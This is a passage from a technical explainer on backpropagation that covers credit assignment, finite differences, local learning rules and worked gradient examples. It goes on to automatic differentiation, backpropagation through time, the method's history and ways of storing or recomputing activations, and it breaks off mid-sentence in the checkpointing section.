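# Backpropagation as self-examination: stored activations, learning in brains, and sample efficiency

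## How a network with many layers learns from one error

Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how to adjust an artificial neural network so that it makes smaller mistakes. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. A computer runs the calculation on an example, keeps the intermediate results, and compares the answer with the right one. It then works back through the intermediate results to find how much each adjustable number contributed to the mistake. Several researchers found versions of the method independently. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* as a way to train "networks of neurone-like units". Most neural networks in use today, including large language models, still learn this way.

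Backpropagation trains a network using a stored record of the network's own activity. Some writers see this as a kind of self-examination, or even primitive introspection, while others see it as ordinary calculus. Brains may not learn this way. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible", though Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain*, describe renewed interest in whether it helps to explain learning in the cortex. People also seem to learn from far fewer examples than networks do. The difference in method might explain this gap, but whether the gap exists is disputed. One reply to the online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* maintains that the brain needs much less data than existing networks, while granting that "pinning down the comparison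 is a bit subtle".

### The parts of a network

A small network that recognizes handwritten digits is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. The example comes from *What is backpropagation really doing?* (Sanderson and Pullen, 2017), a lesson for beginners.

A unit is one small step of the calculation: it takes in several numbers and puts out one. In the digit reader, one unit at the end stands for "this is a 2", another for "this is a 3", and so on. A weight is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, so that a weight of 2 doubles whatever comes through it and a weight of −1 flips its sign. The unit's activation is the value it takes when the network processes a given input. Suppose two units have activations 0.5 and 0.8 and feed a third unit through weights of 2 and −1. The third unit's total input is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The unit passes this total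 through a fixed function to get its activation; one common choice leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero, which here gives 0.2 again. (Most units also add a constant, the bias. A bias behaves exactly like a weight on an input that always equals 1, so "weights" will cover biases too from here on.)

A layer is a group of units that all take their inputs from the previous group. The digit reader has four layers: an input layer that holds the image, two middle layers, and an output layer with one unit per digit. The middle layers are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output. Although this is a small network, it has 13,002 weights. The forward pass computes the output from the input, layer by layer.

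The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Sanderson and Pullen take the difference between each output unit's activation and the value it should have, square it, and add up the squares. If the image shows a 2, the unit for 2 should have an activation of 1 and the rest 0. An activation of 0.2 on the unit for 2 adds 0.64 to the loss, and an activation of 0.5 on the unit for 3 adds 0.25.

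The gradient is a list of the rates at which the loss changes with each weight. In the lesson's example, one weight's entry has size 3.2 and another's has size 0.1, so a tiny change to the first weight changes the loss 32 times as much as the same change to the second.

Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its entry in the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the two weights just mentioned move by 0.032 and 0.001, which together lowers the loss by about 0.01 × (3.2² + 0.1²), or 0.10. The computer then calculates a new gradient, because the old one was accurate only near the old weights, and steps again. In practice, it averages the gradient over a batch of perhaps a hundred examples, because a network trained only on pictures of 2s would end up classifying every picture as a 2.

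Strictly speaking, backpropagation is only a way to compute the gradient. Gradient descent works the same way however the gradient is obtained. People often confuse the two terms in casual use, but the distinction matters when asking what a brain would have to do differently.

### The credit assignment problem

With a single layer of weights, learning is fairly easy. Each output unit has a target, so each weight can change in proportion to the unit's error multiplied by the incoming activation, as in older methods such as the perceptron. Hidden units have no targets. The training data don't specify what the forty-third unit in the second layer should do when the input is a 2. Yet the interesting learning happens in the hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues stress that these units come to represent important features of the task, and that this ability to create new features distinguishes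 backpropagation from the perceptron's procedure.

There is one error at the output, and thousands or trillions of weights may have contributed to it. Credit assignment means working out how much each weight contributed. *The brain as a blueprint* compares it to asking which moves won or lost a game of chess. The comparison is useful up to a point, because a weight's effect, like a move's value, depends on what comes after it. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2016) explains that the effect of an early-layer change on behaviour depends on the current connections in the layers downstream.

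The effect of changing an early weight depends on the weights after it. Suppose an input of 1 passes through an early weight and then a late weight, with nothing in between, so that the output is the product of the two weights. If the late weight is 3, raising the early weight by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. If the late weight is −3, the same change lowers the output by 0.3, and if it is 0, the output doesn't change. The early weight and the activation passing through it aren't enough to determine which case applies. Dividing responsibility for the error equally among the weights fails for the same reason, because the early weight's correct share can be large, zero, or of the opposite sign, depending on the late weight.

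In a brain, "somewhere else" can be far away. The brain's counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Baldi and Sadowski (2015) write in *A Theory of Local Learning* that if a synapse were magnified a million times, it would be the size of a fist, and the violin bow it should help control would be 1,000 miles away.

### Why not try each weight in turn?

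There is an obvious way to get the gradient without any cleverness. Run the network and note the loss $L$. Nudge one weight by a small amount $\epsilon$, run the network again, and see how far the loss has moved:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} \approx \frac{L(w_j+\epsilon)-L(w_j)}{\epsilon}$$

The "finite difference" method then restores the weight and repeats the process with the next one. It requires no knowledge of the network's structure, and for small $\epsilon$ its answer is very nearly right. It also solves the problem of the two weights in a row, because the effect of the nudge passes through everything downstream.

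This method takes too many forward passes to be practical. The digit reader needs one pass for the starting loss and one for each weight, 13,003 in all, to get the gradient for a single image. At a thousand passes a second, one small training step takes 13 seconds, even though the network is simple enough for a beginner to build in an afternoon.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a current language model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion of them. At the same thousand passes a second, one gradient would take about 89 years. However, the model does not use all its weights at once. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to its makers' announcement on Kimi, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 activates only 104 billion weights at a time, by routing its input to 16 of 896 specialised blocks. Nudging a weight in an idle block changes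 nothing, so one could skip those weights. One fragment of text would then take a little over three years, but a batch of varied text would soon use the other blocks too.

Different machines can test different weights at the same time, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. A network with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many forward passes, and each pass takes about ten times as much computation, so the total grows about a hundredfold. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first to compute how the loss depends on each activation and weight. The backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, or a small multiple of it, whether the network has thirteen thousand weights or three trillion.

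Nudging is still used where backpropagation is awkward. *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) considers it for a network made of optical hardware, which can't simply run the calculation backward. That version takes two forward passes per weight but needs very little memory. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) notes that nudging each unit's total input, instead of each weight, makes the time grow with the number of units. Between two fully connected layers of a thousand units each, that means a thousand nudges instead of a million.

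Another shortcut is to nudge every weight at once, at random, and see whether the loss goes up or down. This takes only two forward passes per update, or $P+1$ to try $P$ different random sets of nudges. The result is noisy because each change in the loss combines the effects of nudging all the weights. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) tests this approach on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, in comparisons of up to 22,500 passes through the data.

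### Local and global learning rules

A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals physically present at that connection. A global rule also needs values from elsewhere in the network, such as the weights of later layers. Baldi and Sadowski write the simplest local case as

$$\Delta w_{ij} = F(O_i, O_j, w_{ij})$$

where $O_j$ is the activation of the sending unit, $O_i$ that of the receiving unit, and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. The best-known example goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. In its plainest form the change is proportional to $O_i O_j$. If the two activations are 0.8 and 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.04, and it goes up by 0.04 whether the network's answer was right or wrong.

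Baldi and Sadowski argue that in a network whose activity flows only forward, rules of this type leave the early weights depending on the inputs alone. The best setting of those weights nearly always depends on the desired outputs too, so the rule cannot find it, whatever function $F$ it uses. They say the argument would satisfy a physicist rather than a mathematician, and they exclude trivial cases, such as a training set so small that the last layer can learn it on its own. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that information about the target has to reach the early weights by some physical route, which they call a learning channel. They suggest that in a brain, some of the many feedback connections between processing stages might act as this channel.

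Backpropagation's update is proportional to $B_i O_j$, where $B_i$ is the error signal for the receiving unit, the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's total input. Baldi and Sadowski say that whether this update is local depends on whether $B_i$ counts as a local variable. Once the error signal has reached the connection, the last step only multiplies two numbers that are already there, but delivering the signal is non-local. Random nudging also has a local and a non-local part. A physical connection can hold its own nudge, and all it needs from outside is the change in the loss, a single number that the hardware can broadcast to every connection. When someone calls a rule "local", it helps to ask which signals they assume are already at the connection and how those signals got there.

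### What sample efficiency means

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In *ConceptACT*, a robot study, learners watched human demonstrations of a sorting task. The new method came close to its best performance with half of the demonstrations, while the standard method needed all of them to do about as well. The new method was more sample efficient on that task, but this result doesn't show which method used less processor time, memory or electricity.

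Learners can often trade these quantities against one another. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) draws the line by reserving the word "learning" for updates that depend on newly observed experience, and using "planning" for any extra computation that improves behaviour without consuming more data. Going through the same 60,000 digits 22,500 times is a huge amount of computation and not one new digit. (Whether a repeat should count as experience is a fair question, and it comes back when one of the learners is a person who can remember yesterday.)

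Suppose two copies of a network see the same examples in the same order, but one computes the gradient by backpropagation and the other by finite differences. Apart from small approximation errors, they make the same weight changes and so learn the same things, even though the second copy may do a trillion times as much computation. The speed of backpropagation is therefore not evidence about how many examples a learner needs. A different learning rule could alter that number only by changing the weights differently, for instance by following a noisier estimate of the gradient or something other than the gradient.

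## How the backward pass uses what the forward pass stored

Nudging weights one at a time is wasteful because the computer calculates each nudge's effect all the way through to the loss, then discards the intermediate results. Backpropagation keeps the activations from a single forward pass. It then calculates, once per unit, how strongly the unit affects the loss, and uses that number for every weight that feeds the unit. Both ways of avoiding repeated work can be seen in a network small enough to calculate by hand.

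### A network with two weights

The two-weight network is a chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input $x$ is 1. It passes through a weight $w_1 = 2$, so the hidden unit's total input is 2. The hidden unit applies the function that replaces negative totals with zero, known as ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), so its activation is 2 as well. That activation passes through a weight $w_2 = 0.5$ to the output unit, which applies no function, and the output is 1. The target is 3. Taking the loss as half the squared difference gives $\tfrac12(1-3)^2 = 2$. (The half is there for convenience. Differentiating a square produces a factor of 2, and the half cancels it.)

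The backward pass takes four steps:

1. Start at the output. The loss changes with the output at a rate of output minus target, which is 1 − 3 = −2. Since the output unit applies no function, this is also its error signal. It is negative because raising the output would lower the loss.
2. Find the gradient for $w_2$. The output is $w_2$ times the hidden activation of 2, so a tiny increase in $w_2$ raises the output by twice as much. The gradient is −2 × 2 = −4. That second factor is the stored hidden activation.
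3. Find the hidden unit's error signal. A tiny increase in the hidden activation raises the output by half as much, because $w_2$ is 0.5. ReLU has a slope of 1 here, because its total input was positive. The error signal is −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1.
4. Find the gradient for $w_1$. The hidden unit's total input is $w_1$ times the stored input of 1, so the gradient is −1 × 1 = −1.

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves $w_1$ from 2 to 2.1 and $w_2$ from 0.5 to 0.9. The new output is 2.1 × 0.9 = 1.89, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.62. The fall predicted from the gradient alone is 0.1 × (4² + 1²) = 1.7, but the actual fall is 1.38. The two are much closer with a step size of 0.01, where the predicted fall is 0.17 and the actual fall is 0.167.

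Nudging each weight gives nearly the same answers. Raising $w_1$ by 0.01 moves the loss from 2 to 1.9900125, a rate of −0.99875, and raising $w_2$ by 0.01 gives a rate of −3.98.

In general, the computer has to store the hidden activations or compute them again, because it can't recover them from the output alone. This network is an exception, since the computer could divide the output, 1, by $w_2$ to get the hidden activation, 2. With two hidden units, the output would be a sum of two products, and many different pairs of activations would give the same sum.

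The backward pass also has to use the old weights throughout. If it changed $w_2$ to 0.9 before step 3, it would compute the hidden unit's error signal as −1.8, but the correct value is −1 for the old network and −1.08 for the new one.

A large error can still produce zero gradients, because the gradients also depend on the stored values. Suppose $w_1$ had started at −2. The hidden unit's total input is then −2, its activation is 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 4.5, more than double what it was. Yet both gradients are zero, so gradient descent changes neither weight. The gradient for $w_2$ is the error signal times the stored activation, which is 0, and the gradient for $w_1$ has ReLU's slope as a factor, which is 0 for a negative total. In a bigger network, other examples will usually activate such a unit.

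### The recursion for any number of layers

For a layered network the forward pass is

$$z_l = W_l\,a_{l-1}, \qquad a_l = f(z_l)$$

Here $a_{l-1}$ is the list of activations in layer $l-1$, with $a_0$ standing for the network's input. $W_l$ is a table of weights, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. The list $z_l$ holds the total inputs, and $f$ acts on each of them separately. Write $\delta_{l,i}$ for the error signal of unit $i$ in layer $l$:

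$$\delta_{l,i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{l,i}}$$

Baldi and Sadowski write this quantity as $B_i$. The derivation needs only the chain rule, which multiplies rates along a path and adds the results where paths meet.

Take the weight from unit $j$ in layer $l-1$ to unit $i$ in layer $l$. Changing it by a tiny $\epsilon$ changes unit $i$'s total input by $\epsilon\, a_{l-1,j}$ and has no other direct effect. The loss therefore changes by $\delta_{l,i}$ times that amount, which gives

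$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{l,ij}} = \delta_{l,i}\,a_{l-1,j}, \qquad\text{or for the whole table}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = \delta_l\,a_{l-1}^{\mathsf T}$$

The superscript $\mathsf T$ means "transposed", with rows and columns swapped. The product of a column and a row is a multiplication table of each error signal in the layer times each activation that fed the layer.

Now for the error signals themselves. Changing unit $i$'s total input by $\epsilon$ changes its activation by $f'(z_{l,i})\,\epsilon$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. That change reaches every unit $k$ in the next layer through its own weight, and the loss responds to each of those units at the rate $\delta_{l+1,k}$. Adding up the routes gives

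$$\delta_{l,i} = f'(z_{l,i})\sum_k W_{l+1,ki}\,\delta_{l+1,k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta_l = f'(z_l)\odot\left(W_{l+1}^{\mathsf T}\,\delta_{l+1}\right)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Suppose a unit has a positive total input and feeds two units through weights of 0.5 and −1, and those two have error signals of −2 and −0.5. With ReLU, its own error signal is 0.5 × (−2) + (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5. Raising its activation would help through one route and do some harm through the other.

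The forward pass sums along a row of the table to combine everything arriving at one unit. The backward pass uses the transpose because it sums down a column, over everything that one unit affected.

The recursion starts with a value computed from the loss. If the loss is half the squared error and the output unit has no activation function, this value is the output minus the target, as in the two-weight network. Language models usually end by converting scores into probabilities, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. The error signal for each score is then the probability minus 1 for the correct word and the probability itself for every other word. If three words get probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the error signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1.

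*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025), a thesis on learning rules that a brain might be able to use, gives the same recursion and has the forward pass store both the activations and the total inputs. The backward pass uses both. The gradient for $W_l$ contains $a_{l-1}$, and the error signal for layer $l$ contains the slope $f'(z_l)$, which the computer can't evaluate without knowing where on the curve the unit was. The error signal also contains $W_{l+1}$, which the computer still has as long as nothing has overwritten it.

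### What each operation has to keep

The need to store activations comes mostly from multiplication. The derivative of $uv$ is $v$ with respect to $u$ and $u$ with respect to $v$, so the backward pass needs both values. Addition doesn't require storing the terms, because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1 whatever the term's value. Other operations fall between these two in how much they need stored.

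| Operation | What the backward pass needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | nothing | every term has a rate of 1 |
| Linear layer ($W a$) | its input $a$, and $W$ | each multiplies the other |
| ReLU | the sign of its total input | the slope is 1 or 0 |
| Exponential | its output | the slope equals the output |
| Square root | its output | the slope is 1 ÷ (2 × output) |
| Softmax | its output | the slopes depend only on the outputs |
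| Attention | its queries, keys and values | it multiplies them together |

For ReLU, one bit per unit is enough to determine the slope, and in practice that bit often needs no extra storage. In the two-weight network, the backward pass used the stored 2 to compute the gradient for $w_2$. Because the 2 was positive, it also showed that ReLU's slope was 1.

Softmax is the function that converts a list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. If its outputs are $p_i$, and the loss changes with them at rates $g_i$, then the error signal for score $j$ is

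$$\delta_j = p_j\Big(g_j - \sum_i p_i\,g_i\Big)$$

The formula doesn't use the scores, so the computer can discard them once it has the outputs. In the three-word example, the loss is $-\log 0.2$, which changes with the second probability at a rate of −1/0.2 = −5 and doesn't depend directly on the others. The sum is 0.2 × (−5) = −1, and the formula gives 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × (−4) and 0.1 × 1, the same error signals as before.

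Attention lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. Linear layers compute three lists of numbers for each position, called the query, key and value. The computer multiplies a position's query with the keys of other positions to get scores, applies softmax to turn the scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. Almost every step multiplies two computed quantities, and the gradient for each depends on the other, so much has to stay in memory. Computing the gradient for a query requires the keys, the gradient for a key requires the queries, and the gradient for the proportions requires the values. The gradient for the values requires the proportions, which the computer can either store or recompute from the queries and keys. Recomputing them can save a lot of memory, because a text of a thousand positions has up to a million proportions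 for each set of queries and keys.

ReLU has no slope at exactly zero, where its graph has a corner, so software assigns one, usually 0. This can give a wrong answer. For example, ReLU($t$) − ReLU(−$t$) equals $t$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that assigns 0 at the corner computes a slope of 0 at $t = 0$. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) uses a generalised gradient that describes what the software computes. It agrees with the ordinary gradient except on a set of points with zero volume, and methods that use it keep their convergence guarantees. The errors at corners therefore seldom spoil training.

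### Why one backward sweep is enough

Each weight requires one multiplication in the forward pass and up to two in the backward pass. One of these multiplies an error signal by the weight to send the signal back, and the other multiplies an error signal by an activation to get the weight's gradient. A backward pass through many layers of equal width therefore takes about twice as many multiplications as a forward pass.

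The digit reader needs less computation. Its images have 784 pixels, its two hidden layers have 16 units each, and it has 10 outputs, so its forward pass takes 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 multiplications, not counting the biases and the function $f$. The backward pass takes another 12,960 for the gradients but only 416 to send error signals back, because the pixels don't need error signals. Its total is 13,376, about 3% more than the forward pass.

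Backpropagation is efficient because the computer finds each error signal once and reuses it, as Montanari, Bullo and colleagues explain in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026). If a thousand weights feed a unit, they all share that unit's error signal and the downstream calculation behind it. A method that treated each weight separately would repeat that calculation a thousand times.

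Backpropagation is reverse-mode automatic differentiation applied to a network's loss. This general technique breaks any numerical program into elementary operations, records their values as the program runs, and then works back through the record. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, gives a short proof that computing the whole gradient takes at most a constant times as much computation as the original program, and that the constant doesn't depend on the number of weights. The proof treats the program as a graph, with an arrow from each value to every operation that uses it. The backward sweep handles each arrow exactly once, using one multiplication, one addition and one local slope. Elementary operations take only a few inputs each, so the number of arrows, and therefore the work of the sweep, is at most a fixed multiple of the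 number of operations. This result is usually called the cheap gradient principle, and *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the underlying observation to Phil Wolfe.

*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a widely used survey, puts the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Bolte and colleagues prove a limit of 5 for programs built from arithmetic, logarithms, exponentials and ReLU, if every operation counts the same. For a single multiplication, the 5 consists of one operation to compute the product, plus a multiplication and an addition for each of the two inputs in the backward pass. Some accounts quote a constant of 3 from work by Walter Baur and Volker Strassen in 1983, but *How to Look Inside the Black Box* points out that their count leaves out additions and multiplications by constants, so the 3 can't be compared directly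 with the 5.

Storing values from the forward pass can save many multiplications. Suppose a function multiplies a thousand inputs together. Its rate of change with respect to any one input is the product of the other 999, which takes 998 multiplications, so finding all thousand rates separately takes almost a million. Backpropagation takes about three thousand across both passes. On the forward pass, the computer stores each running product. On the backward pass, it builds up the product of the inputs that come after each input, and multiplies that by the stored product of the inputs that come before it to get the rate.

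### Forward mode

The chain rule can be applied forward as well as backward. Forward-mode automatic differentiation applies it in the same order as the program runs. Along with each value, the computer calculates how fast that value changes with one chosen weight.

If $w_1$ is the chosen weight in the two-weight network, the hidden unit's total input changes with $w_1$ at a rate of 1, because the input is 1. ReLU passes that rate on unchanged. The output then changes at a rate of 0.5, and the loss changes at a rate of −2 × 0.5 = −1. This is the exact gradient for $w_1$, whereas a nudge of 0.01 gave an approximation, −0.99875. To get the gradient of −4 for $w_2$, the computer has to repeat the calculation with $w_2$ as the chosen weight.

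Forward mode removes the approximation error of finite differences but keeps their main drawback, a pass for every weight. In *Why Backprop Goes Backward*, Gundersen traces this drawback to repeated terms. For two weights feeding the same unit, the chain rule gives two long products that differ only in one factor at the upstream end. A forward calculation starts with that factor, so it has to carry two separate results through all the shared factors. A backward calculation starts at the loss, works through the shared factors once, and splits only at the last step.

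In large layers, the order of multiplication greatly changes the amount of computation. With a thousand units per layer, each backward step multiplies a list of error signals by a table of weights, which takes a million multiplications. Working forward from all thousand units of an early layer at once means multiplying one table by another at each step, which takes a billion by the schoolbook method.

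Going backward takes less computation because the loss is a single number. Computing the gradients of $m$ separate losses would take $m$ backward sweeps. For a program with one adjustable number and a thousand outputs, forward mode is better because one pass gives all thousand derivatives. Training instead involves up to trillions of weights and one loss, so a single backward sweep gives the derivative for every weight.

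Forward mode has one clear advantage, which is that it uses each activation as soon as the computer produces it, so no activations have to stay in memory for a later pass. Reverse mode has to keep what *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes as a "tape" of the forward pass, and the tape grows with the length of the calculation.

Reverse mode has other limits too. It computes first derivatives efficiently, but second derivatives describe how each weight's gradient changes with every weight, so there are $n^2$ of them for $n$ weights. Computing them all by the standard methods takes about $n$ times as long as running the program itself. Reverse mode also needs a record of elementary operations to work back through, and optical hardware doesn't supply one.

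### The backward pass as a second network

The recursion for the error signals looks a lot like a forward pass. It multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adjusts each entry, and passes the result to the next layer. *A Brief Introduction to Automatic Differentiation for Machine Learning* (2021) describes reverse mode as constructing a second program, called the "adjoint", which runs in the opposite order to the original. For a neural network, the adjoint is itself a network, with one unit for each unit of the original and one reversed connection for each connection. Its input is the error at the original network's output, and its activations are the error signals.

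The second network is linear in its input, the output error, but the forward network generally isn't linear in its own input. Changing the target in the two-weight network from 3 to 5 leaves the forward pass unchanged but doubles the output error from −2 to −4, and both gradients double too, to −8 and −2. In the forward network, flipping the input from 1 to −1 changes the output from 1 to 0, whereas a linear network would have given −1.

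In the backward pass, ReLU acts only as a switch, set by the sign of the unit's total input in the forward pass. If that total was positive, error signals of either sign get through, and if it was negative, none do. The second network doesn't apply ReLU to the error signals themselves, so the hidden unit in the two-weight network passed back the negative signal from the output at full strength.

This means that the stored activations determine which linear network the error passes through. If the digit reader used ReLU in its 32 hidden units, those units could in principle be on or off in $2^{32}$ combinations, about 4.3 billion, and each combination would give a different set of open routes for the error. The error signals do not alter the routes. Given the weights and the activations, the backward pass is a fixed set of multiplications and additions. (The use of the network's own record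 in this way is what prompts talk of self-examination.)

The second network also has to use the same weights as the first, transposed. This is called weight transport. Suppose the backward pass through the two-weight network used −0.5 in place of $w_2 = 0.5$. The hidden unit's error signal would be +1 instead of −1, and gradient descent would lower $w_1$ to 1.9 when it should have raised it to 2.1. A computer meets this requirement easily because both passes read the weights from the same memory. If physical connections carry signals in only one direction, a separate set of return connections would have to match the forward ones and keep matching them as they changed.

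### Sequences

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activations back in at the next step. With $h_t$ for the activations at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the new input, a simple version is

$$z_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t, \qquad h_t = f(z_t)$$

A recurrent network uses the same two tables of weights, $W$ and $U$, at every step. Its connections form a loop, but a backward pass needs a place to start and a place to stop, so we treat the loop as a sequence of steps, each depending only on earlier ones. A network that reads 50 words becomes a layered network with 50 layers, all with the same weights. Applying the backward pass to this unrolled network is called backpropagation through time.

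Two things change in the formulas. The loss may depend on the activations at every step and not just the last, so each step adds its own contribution $g_t$, the rate at which the loss changes with $h_t$ directly. And because $W$ is used at every step, its gradient is the sum of what each use contributes:

$$\delta_t = f'(z_t)\odot\left(W^{\mathsf T}\delta_{t+1} + g_t\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t \delta_t\,h_{t-1}^{\mathsf T}$$

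A small example has one ReLU unit with a starting activation of 1, a recurrent weight of 2 and no other inputs. Its activations over three steps are 2, 4 and 8. The final target is 10, so the loss is again 2 and the final error signal is again −2. From the last step back to the first, the error signals are −2, −4 and −8, and the activations that fed those steps were 4, 2 and 1. Each use of the weight therefore contributes −8, and the gradient is −24. Differentiating the output directly gives the same result, because the output is the weight cubed, its slope at 2 is 12, and −2 × 12 = −24.

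The error signal doubled at each step back. Over 50 steps it would grow by a factor of $2^{50}$, about a million billion, and with a weight of 0.5 it would shrink by the same factor. Montanari and colleagues list these exploding and vanishing gradients among the well-known difficulties of training recurrent networks, and they also list several network designs meant to reduce them. Deep layered networks can have the same problem, but it tends to be worse in recurrent networks because a long sequence means many steps and the same weights multiply the signal at every step. Scardecchia notes that networks with chaotic activity, in which tiny disturbances grow quickly, are especially prone to exploding gradients. This happens because the same slopes that magnify a disturbance on the way forward magnify the error signal on the way back.

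Backpropagation through time also has to keep the activations from every step, and its backward pass can't begin until the sequence, or at least a chunk of it, is over. People often cut a long sequence into chunks to save memory. Error signals stop at the boundary between chunks, so the gradient leaves out any effect an earlier chunk had on a later loss.

Most current language models avoid the loop during training. They process all the positions in a text together, layer by layer, so the backward pass goes back through the layers rather than through the text word by word. Error signals still travel from later words to earlier ones through the attention operation, but they can do so within a single layer.

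### Who discovered it

Several people have a claim to the algorithm. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* traces its essence to continuous-time control theory around 1960, and Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, notes that people in various fields have suggested the method since the late 1960s, if not earlier. Seppo Linnainmaa said he got the idea in a Copenhagen park in 1970, and he used it to study how rounding errors accumulate in a calculation. According to the online post *Who invented backpropagation?*, his master's thesis of that year included computer code for the method but did not mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish and never published, and Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, concludes that Linnainmaa "has priority but no paternity". Paul Werbos has said that he developed the algorithm in 1971. He discussed its use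 for neural networks in 1974 but, by Liu's account, could not get it published until around 1982. In 1980, Bert Speelpenning wrote a program that generated the reverse sweep automatically from ordinary code. David Parker rediscovered the method in 1985, and Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in 1986, having learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery.

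## Storing, recomputing or reconstructing activations

The backward pass needs an activation only when it reaches the layer that uses it, so the computer doesn't have to keep that activation in memory from the forward pass until then. People often describe storage as part of backpropagation itself. Spyra (2025), for example, writes in *Beyond Backpropagation* that the algorithm "requires the storage of all intermediate activations", which is slightly too strong.

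In the two-weight network, the computer could store the hidden activation, recompute it from the input and $w_1$, or recover it by dividing the output by $w_2$. The gradient is the same in every case, but the methods take different amounts of memory and computation and can fail in different ways. For instance, the division is impossible if $w_2$ is 0.

### Storing everything

When a network is only running inference, the computer can discard a layer's activations as soon as it has calculated the next layer's. In training, it uses the activations again during the backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse order. It therefore has to store the first layer's activations while it works through all the other layers in both directions, so memory use grows in proportion to depth.

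Memory also grows with batch size, because each example has its own activations while all examples share the weights. For one image, the digit reader stores 784 pixels and 32 hidden activations, a total of 816 numbers, compared with its 13,002 weights. For a batch of a hundred images it stores 81,600, more than six times the number of weights. In a language model, each position in the text also has its own activations, so memory grows with sequence length too.

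Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out how many bytes one layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has to keep:

$$\text{bytes per layer} = s\,b\,h\left(34 + \frac{5\,a\,s}{h}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of positions in the sequence, $b$ is the number of sequences in the batch, and $h$ is the number of activations that represent each position between layers. $a$ is the number of attention heads, each with its own set of queries and keys. Most values take two bytes each.

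The 34 covers everything whose size grows in proportion to $s$. Attention contributes 11, the two large linear layers that follow it contribute 19, and steps that rescale the activations contribute 4. The other term multiplies out to $5as^2b$. Each head compares every position with every other, which gives $s^2$ proportions, and each proportion needs five bytes. Two bytes store the softmax output. The other three are for dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. One of these records whether dropout removed the value, and the other two store the result.

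GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, has 96 heads, 96 layers and an $h$ of 12,288. For one sequence of 2,048 positions, $sbh$ is about 25.2 million and $5as/h$ is 80. A layer therefore needs 25.2 million × 114 bytes, or about 2.9 GB, and 96 layers need about 275 GB. The formula ignores small items and assumes that the layers aren't split between machines. Korthikanti and colleagues used A100 graphics processors (GPUs), which had 80 GB of memory each.

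This figure is now history. The $s^2$ term accounts for about 70% of it, and modern attention software doesn't store those proportions.

### Recomputing attention

Korthikanti and colleagues proposed recomputing the attention proportions during the backward pass, because this takes little arithmetic. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions, it saves 70% of the activation memory and adds only 2.7% to the arithmetic.

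*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to compute attention without ever writing the full table of proportions to the GPU's main memory, even on the forward pass. It combines, or "fuses", the steps of attention into one program, which processes the queries and keys in blocks small enough to fit in the fast memory on the chip.

Each softmax proportion depends on every score in its row, but the other scores affect it only through one total, the sum of the row's exponentials. Suppose the exponentials of three scores are 7, 2 and 1. Their total is 10, so the proportions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the computer stores the 10, it can calculate the second proportion from the second score alone, as 2/10. FlashAttention stores one such normalising factor per row and rebuilds the proportions block by block on the backward pass. With 2,048 positions, it stores one number per row instead of 2,048. This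 takes more arithmetic but less time, because fetching the full table from main memory is slower than recalculating it.

The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that the memory attention needs then grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically. In the GPT-3 example, 82 GB of the 275 GB remains. The thesis *Code generation and runtime techniques for enabling data-efficient deep learning training* (2024) reports that adding the 2022 recomputation method to FlashAttention barely changes peak memory, presumably because FlashAttention already does the same job.

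### Checkpointing

The same trade works for whole layers. With checkpointing, the computer stores activations at a few chosen points and recomputes the rest from the nearest stored point. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, divide a network of $n$ layers into $k$ equal segments and store only the values passed between segments. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the computer runs that segment forward again, this time keeping everything. It then goes back through the segment and frees the memory. At its peak it holds about

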